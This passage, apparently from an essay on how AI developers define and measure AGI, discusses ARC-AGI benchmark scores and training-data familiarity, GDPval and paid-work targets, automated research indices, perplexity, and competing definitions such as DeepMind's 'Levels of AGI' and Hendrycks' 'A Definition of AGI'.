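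In 2025 ARC Prize found a different sign of practice. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without naming the test or explaining that the digits stood for colors, but the model matched the digits to the correct colors in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data probably included a lot of ARC material. This may have been unintentional, because people have discussed ARC on the web for years.

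Practice of this kind teaches a model what sort of rule to expect, though it doesn't give the model the answers to private tasks. ARC Prize's table for November 2026 suggests how much difference this familiarity might make.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
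| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Inkling 2 Small is only two points behind the leaders on ARC-AGI-1, yet it can barely play the games. This gap would be very surprising if the grid puzzles measured a general ability to pick up new skills. The smaller models may have practiced on grids, or the games may depend on exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles do not test. Differences in harness could also explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer who had relied on ARC-AGI-1 as a measure of intelligence would have badly overestimated these models.

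The leaders' scores on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to dismiss, because the games were new in 2026 and ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished ones. But 25 games are public, and a company could produce thousands of similar ones for training. ARC Prize's report describes how Astra played, but not what OpenAI had trained it on. A comparison with unfamiliar games of a quite different kind would help. GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8 percent when it beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This suggests the model could already cope with a new game, though the first Slay the Spire had been out for years.

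### What ARC Prize concludes

On the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than a person, even in games they completed. In its launch announcement, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

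Using the same number of actions as people does not make a system equal to them by Chollet's full definition, because ARC-AGI-3 counts what a player does inside the game but not what it learned beforehand. People also bring years of experience to the games, but a person has read only a tiny fraction of the text that a large language model trains on. That extra training should matter little if the games require only the basic knowledge that Chollet listed. But if reading about thousands of video games helps, Astra's efficiency is partly due to skill that OpenAI trained into it beforehand.

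Astra's notes partly support Chollet's old recommendation that researchers write a small language. Astra invented something similar for each game, a compact shorthand with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves, and used it to keep track of the rules. Chollet was right that such a language would be useful, but he expected people to design it.

ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human. It points out that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. ARC Prize had already said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, which is a reply to critics who might see its position as another case of the AI effect. It is now considering tests of self-improvement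 and open-ended innovation.

Chollet, who reviewed the Astra report before publication, had once been much more pessimistic. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reports his claim that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years because language models drew funding away from other approaches. The later scores make that claim hard to maintain. Chollet can still say that the successful systems do more than predict text. He called o3 a breakthrough and guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning much as program synthesis searches through programs, though OpenAI had not published enough about o3 for outsiders to check.

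ARC clearly steered the people who competed in it. They submitted 90 papers in 2025, up from 47 the year before, and ARC Prize added awards because so many of the papers impressed it. At the large laboratories, ARC's effect is easier to see in announcements and the choice of harness than in how models are trained.

### Paid work as a target

OpenAI's own target is older than ARC. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify how a system must learn or limit how much practice it needs. A company could meet it by training a system on each skill separately, with enough data.

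In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare definitions of AGI, including Google's target of AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and a threshold from leaked OpenAI documents. Under that threshold, OpenAI would have reached AGI once it generated $100 billion in profit. The figure mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Fletcher and Khan argue that such definitions affect what companies measure and which problems they put off.

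OpenAI has since turned its target into tests. For GDPval, introduced in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. A model that matched or beat the human in half of the comparisons would be roughly as good as the professionals at those tasks. The judges can recognize good work from experience, without a theory of intelligence.

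A system can meet one kind of target without meeting the other. When Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for it. The news site EconoTimes (2026) observes that this left open whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of AGI.

Paid work seems to have had more influence on the next model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the November 2026 models as "a new standard for professional work". According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI trained the general model to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. The model scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval, while producing 22 percent fewer tokens. Here a target clearly affected what developers built. The result also fits Chollet's warning,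 because a company can train a model to follow clients' slide templates one format at a time.

GPT-6.2 was also the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes users' complaints that the model interrupted long tasks with odd questions and repeated steps in loops. On one index of programming ability it scored 53, the same as its predecessor. These complaints are anecdotes, and a rise from 99.9 to 100 percent could not have predicted much. But Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good test of intelligence should show how well success on it predicts success at real-world tasks. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer do this for the leading models, because they have all nearly completed it.

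### Automated research as a target

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic tracks similar progress with an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model, Claude, leads under human supervision. The index rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.

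An automated AI researcher is a narrow target in one sense, since AI research is a single profession. But a researcher has to read, program, design experiments and notice when a result is wrong, so developers who aim at this target may have to produce fairly broad ability whether or not they want to. Silver and colleagues made the same argument about a squirrel, which needs many abilities to gather nuts. The target also doesn't include a definition of intelligence. If an automated researcher worked well, it might even discover a theory of intelligence, though its developers had built it without one.

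The index is easy to misread. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 projects, and the company then adds 40 small ones because Claude can lead them cheaply. Claude now leads 66 of 140, or 47 percent, though no person has handed over any of the original work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who was leading. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is probably too large for such effects to explain entirely, but outsiders would need to see the underlying projects to judge.

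OpenAI has also suggested a more basic measure, perplexity. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. Perplexity is another way to express a language model's average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's researchers had been reducing perplexity since GPT-2. By offering it as a general measure of progress, they came close to treating a training objective as a measure of intelligence, much as Hutter does with compression.

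### Definitions that come with a score

Other researchers have tried to supply the definition that these targets lack. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates a system on generality and performance. A chess program counts as narrow however well it plays. Performance runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, up to "superhuman". "Levels of AGI" rated the language models of the time as "emerging AGI". It doesn't specify which tasks a tester should include or how to combine them, so two testers could put the same system at different levels.

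*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty colleagues, is more exact. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used classification of human mental abilities. The list has ten abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both scored 0 for long-term memory storage, because neither could reliably learn something in one conversation and keep it for the next.

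The separate scores are more useful than the total. A system that could store no new memories could still reach 90, although a person in that condition would struggle to hold any job. Psychologists can add up people's test scores partly because someone who does well on one test tends to do well on the others, but machines don't have to follow that pattern. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition for another reason. They deny that human ability is general.

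The proposals of 2026 have added definitions instead of settling on one. Fletcher and Khan would draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have eight or more distinct intelligences. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, designs a procedure for comparing existing definitions rather than proposing a new one. Its criteria include who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform educated adults at many mental tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological tests or efficient learning did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence about jobs.

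That exercise shows how much the verdict can depend on the definition, but Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence on efficient learning included the best competition entry's score of 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone repeating the exercise with scores from late 2026 would have to reconsider that part.

There is no clear case of a laboratory changing how it trains a model because of one of these definitions. The best candidate is the score of zero for long-term memory in *A Definition of AGI*, because it identifies a specific fault developers could try to fix. But customers already wanted assistants that remember them, so companies selling assistants had reason to work on memory even without the score.
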